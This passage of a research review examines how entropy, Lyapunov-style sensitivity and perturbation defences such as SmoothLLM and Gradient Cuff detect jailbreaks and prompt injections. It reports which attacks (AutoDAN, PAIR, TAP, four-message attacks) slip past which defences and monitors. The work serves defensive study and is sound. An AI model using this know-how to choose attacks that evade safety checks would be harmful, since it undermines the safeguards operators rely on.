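| The same | Gemma | Trends up |
| Confidence in the first answer token, AutoDAN | Llama 2 | Falls |
| The same | Vicuna | Rises |
| Surprisal of ten answer tokens, jailbreak wrapper | Llama, Mistral | Rises |
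| The same | Vicuna | Falls slightly |
| Entropy of the answer, dictated text | Llama 2, Qwen2.5 | Falls almost to zero |

The disagreement over answers may arise because an attack can leave the model either undecided or certain. For a model that can open its answer in only two ways, by refusing or by complying, the entropy is 0.08 bits when it refuses with 99% probability. An attack that lowers this probability to 50% raises the entropy to 1 bit, but one that lowers it to 1% leaves the entropy at 0.08 bits.

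This fits much of the evidence. Llama 2 was extremely confident when it refused plainly harmful requests, with a SENTRY score of 0.01, and much less confident when a jailbreak succeeded. *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* suggests that safety-trained models keep some tendency to refuse even when a jailbreak succeeds, which would lower their confidence. A model with weak safety training, such as Vicuna, has less conflict between refusing and answering. If this is right, output uncertainty is most useful on models that are already resisting the attack. None of these studies tests the idea directly, for example by plotting entropy against the probability of refusal. The idea also doesn't explain why Gemma differs from the other models at inner layers, where the readings come from the prompt and not from the answer.

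A detector could flag both unusually high and unusually low readings, but it would also flag confident refusals and simple factual answers. It could instead learn from examples which direction indicates an attack, as SPD does, but then it may miss every attack of an unfamiliar type. Nikolenko and colleagues also warn that the harmful direction can shift when a model gets further training, so calibration for one model may not last.

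## What would chaos mean in a language model, and can it be measured?

The entropy measures discussed so far describe a model's predictions on a single prompt. Other measures track how far the model's computations diverge between two nearly identical inputs. The idea comes from chaos theory, which studies systems that follow fixed rules but are hard to predict because tiny differences in their starting state grow exponentially.

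### The Lyapunov exponent

Suppose two copies of a system start a distance $\delta_0$ apart, and the gap between them after $t$ steps is $\delta_t$. The finite-time Lyapunov exponent is the average growth rate of that gap:

$$\lambda_t = \frac{1}{t}\ln\frac{\delta_t}{\delta_0}$$

If a gap grows from 0.001 to 0.008 in three steps, the exponent is (ln 8)/3, or about 0.69 per step. The gap doubles at each step on average, and at that rate it would reach 1 after about ten steps. A negative exponent means the gap is shrinking.

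The Lyapunov exponent proper is the limit of this quantity:

$$\lambda = \lim_{t\to\infty}\Big(\lim_{\delta_0\to 0}\lambda_t\Big)$$

The inner limit makes the result independent of the size of the starting gap, and the outer limit averages out unusual steps. Exponents from short runs can be badly misleading. If a gap is multiplied by 4, 4, 1/8 and 1/8 in successive steps, the exponent is 1.39 after two steps and −0.35 after four. *Reservoir as a Dynamical System* (2026), a tutorial on a type of neural network, describes how finite-time exponents from different segments of a run scatter around the long-run value, less widely as the segments get longer.

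Even a positive long-run exponent isn't enough for chaos, which also requires the motion to stay bounded. Under the rule "double the number", the gap between any two values doubles at every step, so the exponent stays at 0.69, but the numbers grow without limit. If the rule also discards the whole-number part after each doubling, nearby values separate at the same rate but are folded back into the interval between 0 and 1. This second rule is a textbook example of chaos. So growth in the gap over a few steps shows that a system is sensitive, but doesn't establish that it is chaotic.

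### Depth and generation as time

To measure chaos in a language model, we have to decide what counts as time. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, distinguishes three options: the network's layers, the training steps and the generated tokens. Training is over by the time a prompt arrives, which leaves depth (layer to layer) and generation (token to token).

Language models have few layers, usually 6 to about 100 according to Farid. Each layer has its own weights, so no single rule can be applied repeatedly to extend the run past the last layer. The limit as $t$ goes to infinity therefore has no meaning here, and only finite-time exponents are available.

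Generation can last much longer, and it applies the same network at every step. But the state of the system is the whole context, which gains a token at each step, so the system never returns to an earlier state. The classical theory mostly deals with motion in a fixed space. As Farid notes, claims about loops or attractors in generated text are really about the most recent tokens.

### Sensitivity from layer to layer

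Li, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Activation and Chaotic Dynamics in Large Language Models*, adapted the exponent to depth. If $\delta_m$ is a small change to the hidden state at layer $m$, and $\delta_{m,n}$ is the resulting change at layer $n$, their quasi-Lyapunov exponent is the value that

$$\frac{\ln|\delta_{m,n}| - \ln|\delta_m|}{n-m}$$

approaches as $\delta_m$ shrinks to zero.

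A language model differs from a classical system in that its layers are not identical, it has finitely many of them, and its states have a very large number of dimensions.

Li and colleagues measured something much narrower than this definition. They gave a 40-layer Qwen model the input "Cats are animals", changed one number in the hidden state at layer 10, 20, 30 or 39, and recorded how much each number changed one layer later. They labelled a number divergent if it changed by more than the original amount, and convergent otherwise. Shallow layers mostly converged and deep layers mostly diverged, so they infer that the deep layers contain chaotic regions.

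A single step can't support that conclusion, and scoring each number separately can give the wrong sign. Suppose a change of 0.01 in one number moves all 5,120 numbers in a token's hidden state by 0.001. Every position would count as convergent, but the total change, measured as a distance, would be about seven times the original change.

Hidden states also get larger with depth. In the same model, their size grew by a factor of about 1.32 per layer at first and 1.08 per layer from layer 10 on. If the gap between two states grew at the same rate, its exponent would be 0.27 and then 0.075 per layer, even though the states had not moved further apart relative to their size. Farid subtracts this growth when computing exponents for individual layers.

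Another complication is that a network stretches changes by different amounts in different directions. Farid's finite-time exponent uses the direction that grows most over the whole run of $K$ steps:

$$\Lambda_K = \frac{1}{K}\ln\sigma_{\max}\left(J_{K-1}\cdots J_1 J_0\right)$$

Each $J$ is the matrix of derivatives for one step, and $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest factor by which the product can stretch a change. If one layer stretches only the first coordinate by 4 and the next stretches only the second by 4, each layer alone has an exponent of 1.39. Together they stretch a change by at most 4, so the exponent for the pair is 0.69 per layer.

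This happens in real models. Farid measured two small Pythia models at several points in training, using 16-token contexts. In the 12-layer model, the average exponent of individual layers rose from 0.59 to 2.17 during training, but the exponent of the whole stack rose only from 0.45 to 0.58. Adding up the sensitivities of separate layers would therefore enormously overstate the sensitivity of the stack. An exponent of 0.58 over 12 layers still means a roughly thousandfold stretch in the worst direction, though part of that is the growth of the hidden states themselves.

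Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, followed a small change to the input through all the layers of a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. The change grew rapidly in the first few layers, levelled off, and shrank in the last ones. This is nearly the reverse of what Li and colleagues reported. The models and perturbations were different, so the results don't strictly contradict each other, but it isn't yet clear which layers to expect to be sensitive.

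### Why tokens get in the way

The smallest possible edit to a text prompt changes at least one token, so the starting gap between two different prompts can't shrink to zero and the strict definition of chaos doesn't apply. Researchers get around this by making tiny changes to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. But a user who types text can only produce embeddings that match actual tokens, not ones that lie between them.

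The output is discrete too. Under greedy decoding, the model always picks the highest-scoring token. Suppose the top two tokens score 5.0 and 4.9. A change in the model's hidden state that cuts the first token's lead by 0.05 has no effect on the text, but a change that cuts it by 0.11 makes the model pick the second token, and from then on it is continuing a different text.

Jaca and colleagues saw this pattern in about 90% of their pairs of runs. They changed the prompt's embeddings by a total distance of about 0.0004 and let the model write out its reasoning with greedy decoding. At first the two texts were identical and the runs differed only in their hidden states. That difference could shrink, which made the finite-time exponent negative. Then one token differed, and the distance jumped and soon levelled off.

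An exponential curve fits such a jump poorly, and Jaca and colleagues conclude that the exponent can't be robustly estimated globally because tokens are discrete. In a made-up example, a starting gap of 0.0004 leads to a different token after 50 steps and the distance jumps to 0.5, so the average growth rate is 0.14 per step. If the two leading candidates for that token were nearly tied, a gap a thousand times smaller could cause the same jump at the same step. The rate would then be 0.28, whereas a true exponent wouldn't depend on the size of the starting gap.

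Over any fixed number of tokens, a small enough change never switches a token, barring exact ties. A calculation that takes the limits in the proper order would therefore cover only the latent period and leave out the jumps.

Jaca and colleagues instead report the first-divergence time, the number of tokens generated before the two texts first differ. This number depends on how far back the model can attend. When each token could attend only to itself, the texts never diverged. With very short attention windows, they diverged almost immediately. With medium windows, they stayed identical because the altered prompt dropped out of the window before it could change a generated token. With long windows, they diverged again, but later.

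The paper describes its results as hallmark signatures of chaos, including sensitivity and bounded motion. The evidence for sensitivity is good, though the experiments on generated text cover only one model. The boundedness is less informative because normalisation inside the network limits the size of the states that feed each computation, and the main distance measure, cosine distance, can't exceed 2 for any pair of texts, even answers to two unrelated questions.

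### Rounding errors as tiny perturbations

Rounding errors constantly perturb language models. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that a server's order of addition depends on which requests it processes together. The same prompt can therefore get different answers even with greedy decoding.

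*Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compared two 16-bit number formats, BF16 and FP16, on the same hardware. Between 49% and 100% of prompts produced different outputs, depending on the model and task. In one test, the median difference between the top two scores was about 0.00001 for prompts whose outputs diverged and 5.9 for those whose outputs agreed. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tested a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on maths problems under different computing configurations. Over 90% of the examples diverged with BF16, compared with 2.2% with a more precise 32-bit format.

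None of this requires exponential growth. A long answer contains many points where two tokens are almost equally likely, and switching from one to the other at a single point is enough to produce a different text.

Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, examined rounding within a single pass through the network. They moved the input embedding in minute steps and divided the change in the final hidden state by the size of the step. They describe three regimes:

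- The smallest changes disappear in rounding, and the output stays exactly the same.
- Somewhat larger changes set off rounding errors that swamp the real effect. Islam and colleagues call this regime chaotic.
- Larger changes still have effects that outweigh the rounding.

For Llama-3.1-8B on general-knowledge questions, the median ratio was 0 and the mean was about 8.8 million. Most steps had no effect, but a few caused a small jump, and dividing that jump by the tiny step size gave a huge ratio. For example, a jump of 0.0001 after a step of 10⁻¹² gives a ratio of 100 million.

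Such figures mostly reflect rounding in the arithmetic. In one direction where the true sensitivity was 615, a single measurement gave over 900, but averaging 10 to 100 slightly different measurements gave about 600. Rounding also limits how small a useful perturbation can be. Jaca and colleagues had to choose perturbations large enough to stand out from 16-bit rounding but too small to change the first token of the answer.

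### A feedback loop with a measurable exponent

Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, studied a different system that avoids both discrete tokens and a growing context. Jones fed back the average of all token embeddings, weighted by their predicted probabilities, instead of the chosen token. This average can change by arbitrarily small amounts. The prompt stayed fixed and each new average replaced the last, so the state never grew and the same rule applied for as many steps as needed.

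To measure the exponent, he ran two copies of a loop a millionth apart and reset the gap to that size after every step to keep it from levelling off. He usually discarded the first 300 steps and averaged the gap's growth over the next 300. He counted a loop as chaotic if its exponent was above 0.001 and it did not settle into a repeating cycle.

By this test, models from half a billion to about 70 billion parameters were chaotic at some settings of temperature and of a steering vector added to the hidden states. In the smallest model, the highest exponents ranged from 0.62 to 0.85 per step across prompts, so gaps roughly doubled at each step.

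Jones also checked how long the chaos lasted. In two samples of 192 loops labelled chaotic, 16 and 49 loops respectively settled into repeating cycles within 100,000 steps, some after 600 steps and others after as many as 97,500. Most chatbot answers are far too short for anyone to tell lasting chaos from chaos that eventually ends.

Every prompt Jones mapped in the smallest model produced some chaos, even "prompts" that were a single random vector with no text, so the presence of chaos revealed little about the prompt. The prompt mainly affected which settings were chaotic.

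He also used 4,000 multiplication problems to test whether chaos in the loop predicted anything about the model's ordinary answers. The model was 7.1 percentage points less accurate on prompts whose loops were chaotic, but the difference vanished once he accounted for the difficulty of the problems. The entropy of the first answer token explained nearly all of the difference. At least on this task, the chaos measure took a lot of computation and added almost nothing to that entropy, which is available from the model's normal output.

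### Has anyone measured the exponent of generation?

Farid says that the exponent for generation has not been measured in language models, but a summary table in the same paper lists the divergence of nearby generations as measured, citing Jaca and colleagues and Jones. Both can be true, because researchers can observe divergence without measuring a long-run exponent for ordinary text generation.

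| Study | What the researchers changed | Time | What they obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | One number in a hidden state | One layer | Local growth or shrinkage |
| Farid | Hidden states of a 16-token context | All layers | Finite-time exponents |
| Islam and colleagues | Input embedding | One pass | Sensitivity dominated by rounding at small scales |
| Jaca and colleagues | Prompt embeddings | Generated tokens | First-divergence times, no robust exponent |
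| Jones | The averaged embedding fed back | Steps of the loop | Positive exponents for a different system |

Li and colleagues also defined a quasi-Lyapunov exponent for generation but didn't measure it. Jones states that he did not study ordinary generation with a growing context. The difference matters because if his loop fed back only the most likely token, it would have a finite number of possible states, so it would eventually repeat itself and couldn't be chaotic.

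So Farid's statement holds up. More computing power alone would probably not settle the matter, since researchers would first have to agree on what counts as the state and what counts as a small change to it.

### What a detector could compute for one prompt

A detector has to assess a single prompt, perhaps in a fraction of a second. It can't establish chaos in that time, but it could compute several measures of sensitivity. The computing requirements below are rough estimates based on the procedures in these studies.

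| Quantity | Extra computation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between the top two token scores | Almost none | Shows how close a decision is, not how fast gaps grow |
| Growth of a small embedding change through the layers | One pass per change, or 20–200 passes to average out rounding | Depends on the direction and size of the change |
| Largest possible stretch through the network | About 100 passes, for 50 rounds of estimation | The worst direction may not match any possible edit to the text |
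| First-divergence time | At least one extra answer, and more to see the spread | Varies with rounding, and the texts may never diverge |
| Exponent of Jones's loop | About 1,200 single-token steps at one setting | Describes a different system |

Only the top-two difference is a by-product of running the model normally, and it is closely related to the confidence measures used on the first answer token. All the other quantities require extra computation and access to the model's embeddings or internal states. A method that needs dozens of passes through the protected model would probably use more compute than a guard model of similar size.

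Prompt length would affect some of these scores, as it does symbol entropy and CUSUM. Jaca and colleagues found that the largest stretch in the attention layers grew roughly with the square root of the number of tokens, so a prompt four times as long would score about twice as high. Their perturbation had a fixed total size, which has the opposite effect, because spreading it over four times as many tokens moves each one half as far. A detector built on either measurement would need a separate baseline for each prompt length.

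## Do sensitivity measures separate attacks from benign inputs?

Researchers tried using Lyapunov exponents to detect adversarial images several years before anyone proposed similar measures for prompts. These images contain small changes, often invisible to a person, that make a neural network mislabel them. Chaotic systems are also highly sensitive to small changes, so it seemed reasonable that an exponent might expose such images.

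### Exponents computed from pixels

Prabhu, Desai and Whaley (2018) describe their finding in *On Lyapunov exponents and adversarial perturbations* as accidental. They were studying attacks on phone motion sensors, whose readings form a time series, and realised that reading an image's pixels row by row would turn it into a series too. A 28 × 28 pixel handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset becomes a series of 784 brightness values, with position in the image standing in for time.

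A standard algorithm then estimates four exponents from the series. It takes short runs of consecutive values, looks for similar runs elsewhere in the series, and estimates how quickly the values that follow them move apart.

Prabhu and colleagues trained an outlier detector on the exponents of 200 clean digits. They tested it on 200 more clean digits and 100 images made with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label. Ten of the 100 images weren't real attacks because their target was their true label. The detector rejected 100% of the attacks, a figure that seems to exclude those ten, but it also rejected 16.5% of the clean digits. It caught every image from two other attacks but only 4% of those from JSMA, which changes a few chosen pixels.

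Pedraza, Deniz and Bueno (2020), in *Approaching Adversarial Example Classification with Chaos Theory*, extended the test to twelve attacks and three datasets: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs, converted to greyscale). They trained a classifier on the four exponents, using both clean and attacked images. Averaged over the attacks, its accuracy was 89% on MNIST, 85% on Fashion-MNIST and 65% on CIFAR-10, where guessing would give about 50%. (The averages in the paper's text, 91%, 81% and 69%, also cover images with further processing.)

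| Attack | Pixels changed on MNIST, of 784 | Accuracy, MNIST | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 784 | 100% | 83% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 658 | 100% | 59% |
| HopSkipJump | 632 | 99.5% | 48% |
| Spatial (shifts and rotations) | 334 | 80% | 99% |
| Elastic-net | 110 | 74% | 50% |
| Sparse | 20 | 63% | 52% |
| JSMA | 18 | 62% | 52% |

On MNIST, detection accuracy closely follows the number of pixels changed, probably because a digit's plain background has long runs of identical values and altering hundreds of pixels breaks them up. Photographs already vary from pixel to pixel, so the same kind of change is harder to detect.

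Plain Shannon entropy responds in much the same way. Clean MNIST images averaged 1.53 bits, compared with 6.67 after the Carlini–Wagner attack and 1.60 after JSMA. Entropy alone identified Carlini–Wagner images with 99.5% accuracy and JSMA images with 55%. Clean CIFAR-10 images averaged 9.58 bits, and the maximum for an image of 1,024 pixels is 10, so an attack could raise the average only slightly. The CIFAR-10 average is above 8 bits, the maximum for the 256 grey levels that the paper describes, so the calculation probably used unrounded pixel values. Saving the images as ordinary files, which rounds those values, might remove some of the evidence of an attack.

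Routine image processing can also hide an attack. After a standard contrast adjustment, accuracy on Carlini–Wagner images from MNIST fell from 100% to 55%, and their entropy fell to 2.00 bits.

Both studies start from the idea that neural networks behave chaotically, but both compute the exponents without running the network. The four numbers describe the picture's texture, so they would be the same whether or not the attack fools a given network. Pedraza and colleagues suggest that future work apply the theory to the network's internal states.

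### Why an attack need not be sensitive

Kent (2022) objected in *Chaos Theory and Adversarial Robustness* that this kind of detection has a weak theoretical basis. A Lyapunov exponent compares trajectories, so its value for one input is meaningful only relative to similar inputs. An input that is already adversarial is also not necessarily a better starting point for another attack.

For example, suppose a classifier scores images from 0 to 1 and changes its label at 0.5. An image at 0.49 is very sensitive, since a push of 0.02 changes its label. An attack might move it to 0.60, where changing the label again would take a push of at least 0.10, so the adversarial version is less sensitive than the clean one. If the attack instead stopped just past 0.5, closer to the boundary than the clean image was, the adversarial version would be more sensitive. Whether sensitivity reveals an attack therefore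 depends on how far the attacker moves the image.

Kent proposes measuring the sensitivity of the network instead of the input. For a network $h$, an input $x$ and an adversarial change $\delta$, the susceptibility is

$$\psi = \frac{|h(x+\delta)-h(x)|}{|\delta|} = e^{\lambda L}$$

where $L$ is the number of layers and $\lambda$ is the average exponent per layer. In an 18-layer image network, differences grew by a factor of about 747 between input and output, which gives $\lambda$ = (ln 747)/18, or about 0.37. The susceptibility ratio of the whole network is the geometric mean of $\psi$ over many inputs and sizes of attack.

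The ratio was 781 for the 18-layer network and 847 for a similar 152-layer one. Total sensitivity was therefore nearly the same, but the exponent per layer in the deeper network was less than an eighth as large. An attacker cares about the total, so comparing exponents per layer between models can be misleading.

The ratio predicts vulnerability. Its correlation with accuracy under attack was −0.911 at one attack strength, meaning that more susceptible networks made more errors. The ratio could help someone choose between models, but a single number for the network can't be used to tell which of its inputs are malicious. A detector based on Kent's approach would need to measure $\psi$ for each input and compare it with the values for similar harmless inputs.

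### Nobody has tested the exponent on malicious prompts

No published study appears to have compared Lyapunov exponents for jailbreaks or prompt injections with those for harmless prompts. Claims that malicious prompts are chaotic in the mathematical sense therefore have no direct experimental support.

In experiments by Jaca and colleagues, the exponent turned positive only once the two texts differed. A detector could therefore give opposite answers on the same prompt depending on whether it stopped after 20 tokens or 200.

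A detector with "Lyapunov" in its name does exist, but for hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements. Luan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Lyapunov Probes for Hallucination Detection in Large Foundation Models*, trained a small network to read a model's hidden states at three layers and estimate whether the model would answer correctly. They also gave it disturbed versions of the same states. During training, they penalised the probe whenever its confidence rose as the disturbance grew:

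$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Lyapunov}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\max\left(0,\ \frac{\partial V}{\partial \delta}\right)\right]$$

Here $V$ is the probe's confidence and $\delta$ is the size of the disturbance. The name refers to Lyapunov's theory of stability, which concerns whether a system returns to rest after a push. The method doesn't compute a Lyapunov exponent.

The probe beat an ordinary probe without this penalty in 15 of 16 combinations of text model and dataset. Luan and colleagues score detectors by the area under the precision-recall curve, where 100 is perfect. On trivia questions for Llama 2 7B, the score rose from 76.0 to 83.1. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, it rose only from 33.6 to 33.8. Training imposed the fall in confidence under disturbance, so the fall isn't independent evidence that false answers are unstable.

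These results are about hallucinations and shouldn't be applied to attacks without testing. Luan and colleagues expect instability on topics outside the model's knowledge, but jailbreaks often concern topics well within it. A sensitivity measure could therefore miss a jailbreak that produces a stable, harmful answer and flag a harmless question about an obscure fact.

### Turbulence from layer to layer

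*The Laminar Flow Hypothesis* (Rahman, 2025) is the proposal for prompts that comes closest to the language of chaos. Laminar flow is smooth fluid motion, as opposed to turbulence. Rahman hypothesizes that a harmless prompt's hidden state changes direction smoothly from layer to layer, while a jailbreak makes the path irregular by setting the model's safety training against its tendency to follow instructions.

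The method takes the hidden state of the prompt's last token at each layer, $h_l$, and measures how much its direction changes at the next layer:

$$v_l = 1 - \frac{h_l \cdot h_{l+1}}{\|h_l\|\,\|h_{l+1}\|}$$

A value of 0 means no change of direction, 1 means a right angle and 2 means a complete reversal. "Semantic turbulence" is the variance of these values over the middle 80% of the layers. If four changes are 0.02, 0.02, 0.10 and 0.02, their variance is 0.0012. If all four are 0.10, the variance is zero, so a path that turns sharply by the same amount at every layer counts as smooth.

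Turbulence isn't a measure of sensitivity in the Lyapunov sense, because the method doesn't perturb the prompt or follow a second trajectory. Its advantage is that it needs only one pass through the model.

Rahman tested ten harmless prompts and ten jailbreaks on two small models:

| Model | Change in average turbulence under attack |
|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | +75.4% |
| Gemma-2B | −22.0% |

In Qwen2, the average rose from 0.0012 to 0.0021, with a p-value below 0.001. This is good evidence that the two groups of prompts differ, but it is little help in estimating error rates. A detector that made no mistakes on ten harmless prompts could still have an underlying false positive rate of about 26%. Rahman gives no AUROC.

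The two groups also differed in more than intent. One harmless prompt asks for the capital of Bangladesh, while the jailbreaks set up personas, fictional scenarios and fake system commands. Such jailbreaks are usually longer and end differently, and the method reads only the last token. Long harmless role-play prompts would have been a much better comparison.

Rahman argues that the signs are opposite because Qwen2's training leaves safety and helpfulness in conflict, while Gemma detects an attack early and settles into a refusal. This is plausible, but results from only two models can't establish it, and Rahman doesn't report whether either model refused. If the explanation is right, the sign might also vary within one model, with turbulence falling on attacks the model detects and rising on those that bring safety and helpfulness into conflict.

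Attacks produce more turbulence than harmless prompts on some models and less on others, which is a serious problem for a detector. Rahman proposes stopping the model when turbulence exceeds a threshold set for that model. On Gemma, this would tend to stop harmless prompts more often than attacks, whatever the threshold. The operator needs labelled attacks to find out which direction is suspicious, which removes much of the appeal of a method meant to work without examples.

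Flagging both unusually high and unusually low scores avoids having to choose a direction, but it catches fewer attacks than a single threshold on the correct side. Suppose that harmless scores follow a normal distribution, that an attack shifts the average by one standard deviation, and that the operator accepts a 5% false positive rate. A threshold on the correct side would catch 26% of attacks, thresholds on both sides would catch 17%, and a threshold on the wrong side would catch 0.4%.

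*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) avoids the problem by using labelled prompts to learn a direction at each layer that indicates harm. It then measures how closely a prompt's hidden state points in that direction, on a scale from −1 to 1. In Llama 3.1 8B, harmful prompts stayed near zero for about eight layers, rose steadily through the middle of the model and ended above roughly 0.4. Harmless prompts showed no systematic drift. The pattern also appeared in Mistral, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3 models. The labels help to produce this agreement because they determine which direction counts as positive. The method is closer to a trained content classifier than to a test of stability.

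The most useful layers for detection may also depend on the attack. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) computes an anomaly score from all layers and finds the signal mainly in early layers for jailbreaks, middle layers for prompt injections and late layers for backdoors. A single variance over most of the model would mix these signals together. The detector caught all injected text, and all injected code in emails, but it missed some code injected into programming questions, where code is normal.

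### Changing the prompt and checking the answer

A more direct way to test sensitivity is to change the prompt and see whether the model still complies. *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) found that changing 10% of the characters in a GCG suffix could cut its success rate to below 1%. This fragility makes sense if the search scores each suffix only as written, without testing whether similar strings also work.

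SmoothLLM turns this fragility into a defence:

1. It makes several copies of the prompt and randomly changes a fixed percentage of the characters in each.
2. The model answers every copy.
3. A simple test labels each answer as a refusal or a successful jailbreak.
4. The defence takes a majority vote and returns one of the answers that agree with it.

The defence changes the same percentage of characters throughout the prompt, so it works without locating the suffix. A suffix in a long document should receive about as many changes as one in a short request. By contrast, averaging perplexity over a long document dilutes the suffix's effect on the score.

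To analyse the vote, Robey and colleagues assume that an attack fails exactly when at least $k$ characters of the suffix have changed. If $\alpha$ is the chance that one altered copy defeats the attack, the chance that the vote among $N$ copies blocks it is

$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N}\binom{N}{t}\alpha^t(1-\alpha)^{N-t}$$

With $\alpha$ = 0.8 and ten copies, this is 99.4%. With $\alpha$ = 0.3, it is 15%, which is lower than with one altered copy. So voting makes the defence more reliable against fragile attacks and less reliable against robust ones.

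Without a defence, the GCG attack succeeded on 98% of requests to Vicuna and about half of those to Llama 2. With more than six copies and random character replacement, both rates could fall below 1%. Using two copies, which takes one more call than normal, cut the rates to about 14% for Vicuna and 3% for Llama 2 when 10% of the characters were changed.

SmoothLLM needs $N$ model calls, typically up to 20, for every prompt, including harmless ones. Robey and colleagues compare this favourably with the roughly 256,000 queries that GCG uses to build one suffix. But the attacker makes those queries only once per suffix, and at 20 calls per prompt the defence would pass 256,000 calls after 12,800 prompts.

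Changing characters also lowers accuracy on harmless prompts. With 20 copies of each prompt and 5% of characters changed, accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3% for Llama 2 and from 77.4% to 71.9% for Vicuna. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) also finds this trade-off between protection and accuracy unfavourable, and describes the protection against fluent attacks such as PAIR as only moderate. A readable prompt usually keeps its meaning after a few typing errors, so there is less reason to expect character changes to stop a fluent attack.

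The vote is an incomplete measure of sensitivity because a plain harmful request that the model always refuses and an optimised attack that works only as written both produce a majority of refusals. Telling them apart requires comparing the model's responses to the altered copies with its response to the original.

### The slope of refusal

Hu, Chen and Ho (2024) compare attacks with benign inputs in *Gradient Cuff*. They define a prompt's refusal loss as the probability that the model does not refuse it. Because a chat model picks tokens at random, it may refuse a prompt in one run and answer it in another. Gradient Cuff therefore estimates the loss from ten runs. If the model refuses in two of them, the estimated loss is 0.8.

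The first step rejects the prompt if the model refuses more than half the time. The second step tests how easily a surviving prompt's loss changes. For each of ten small random vectors, it adds the vector to the embedding of every token in the prompt and collects ten more answers. If the loss falls from 0.8 to 0.3 after a step of size 0.02, the slope in that direction is −25. The method combines the ten slopes into an estimated gradient and rejects the prompt if the gradient's length exceeds a threshold. The threshold is set so that the two steps together reject at most 5% of a set of harmless prompts.

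With $N$ answers per version and $P$ random directions, the number of model calls is at most

$$N(P+1) = 10 \times 11 = 110$$

Some attacks fail the first step and need only ten calls, but a harmless prompt usually needs all 110. Processing queries together reduces the delay. In one test, ten times as many queries took only 1.3 times as long, though the hardware still had to process every query.

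The second step adds most of the benefit on Vicuna:

| Defence | Attacks refused, LLaMA 2 | Harmless refused, LLaMA 2 | Attacks refused, Vicuna | Harmless refused, Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First step only | 69.8% | 1.2% | 29.6% | 0.8% |
| Both steps | 88.3% | 2.2% | 74.3% | 3.4% |

These refusal rates include prompts that passed both checks but that the model then refused anyway, so they don't measure detection alone. Vicuna refused about 23% of the attacks with no defence. Still, the rise from 29.6% to 74.3% is good evidence that sensitivity adds information that the average refusal rate lacks. In a separate test that supports this, Hu, Chen and Ho raised the number of calls from 10 to 40, and testing more directions improved the catch rate about five times as much as collecting more answers per direction.

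The gradient may be closer to a count of flipped outcomes than to a slope. Suppose a model never refuses the original prompt and always refuses the altered versions. If the method averages the ten directions, and each embedding has 4,096 numbers, as in LLaMA 2 7B, the expected score is about 5 × √(10 × 4,096), or 1,012. The median score for GCG prompts on that model was 1,013, against a threshold of 429. So at least half of these attacks seem to have failed completely under every change, which supports the idea that GCG suffixes are fragile.

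Other attacks were less fragile. The table shows the share of attacks refused on Vicuna, with results for two rival defenses that Hu, Chen and Ho tested. TAP is similar to PAIR but explores several rewrites at once. AutoDAN here is the genetic version.

| Attack | Gradient Cuff | SmoothLLM, 110 copies | Perplexity filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 89% | 56% | 100% |
| AutoDAN | 49% | 0% | 1% |
| PAIR | 69% | 25% | 24% |
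| TAP | 57% | 43% | 18% |
| Base64 | 100% | 91% | 43% |
| Translated requests | 81% | 34% | 54% |
| Average | 74% | 41% | 40% |
| Harmless prompts refused | 3.4% | 0% | 5.8% |

Gradient Cuff has the best average by a wide margin, but it misses about half of the AutoDAN prompts. A perplexity filter does better on GCG and needs no extra answers, so generating them is worthwhile mainly for readable or encoded attacks.

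The comparison is probably unfair to SmoothLLM, which changed 20% of the characters in each copy. Robey and colleagues had found that a model may reply that such garbled text isn't a valid question. A test that looks for phrases such as "I'm sorry" counts this reply as a successful attack, even though it is harmless.

When GPT-4 judged the answers instead, the gap narrowed. On Vicuna, attacks succeeded 46% of the time with no defence, 24% with SmoothLLM and 13% with Gradient Cuff. On LLaMA 2, the rates were 16%, 1.9% and 2.8%, so SmoothLLM did about as well as Gradient Cuff. But SmoothLLM made the models less useful. With it, the two models scored only 27% and 30% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, compared with 38% and 46% with Gradient Cuff.

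Hu, Chen and Ho measured false positive rates on 100 ordinary requests from a public chatbot-comparison site, after removing toxic ones. Most such requests are far from anything the model would refuse. But a harmless question that sounds dangerous may get an answer in some runs and a refusal in others. Small changes to the question could then easily change how often the model refuses, and it would have the same steep refusal loss as an attack.

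## Which attacks look ordinary, and which harmless prompts look suspicious?

An attacker can get past a detector without knowing about it if the prompt lacks the property that the detector measures, and a harmless prompt can have that property by accident. The most direct evidence on missed attacks comes from *Breaking the Assumptions*, an August 2026 audit in which Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy tested six defences on jailbreaks written in ordinary language.

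### An audit with predictions fixed in advance

The audit used 100 jailbreak prompts, mostly from more than 40 public sources such as Reddit, GitHub and Discord. The prompts average about 400 tokens and typically ask the model to play a character, consider a hypothetical scenario or continue a story. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy ran them on six publicly downloadable models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. Before looking at the results, they wrote down what each defence assumes about attacks and what the data should look like if these prompts violated that assumption.

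Many of the audit's 13,800 records repeat the same prompt at different settings, so they provide much less independent evidence than 13,800 different prompts would. The table covers three of the six defences. Its last two columns come from a separate set of attacks that spread the request over four messages.

| Model | Success, no defence | Success, perplexity filter | Success, SmoothLLM | Success, four-message attacks | Four-message attacks flagged by monitor |
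|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 0% | 5% | 0% | 21.0% | 26.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 1.2% | 4% | 75.7% | 12.7% |
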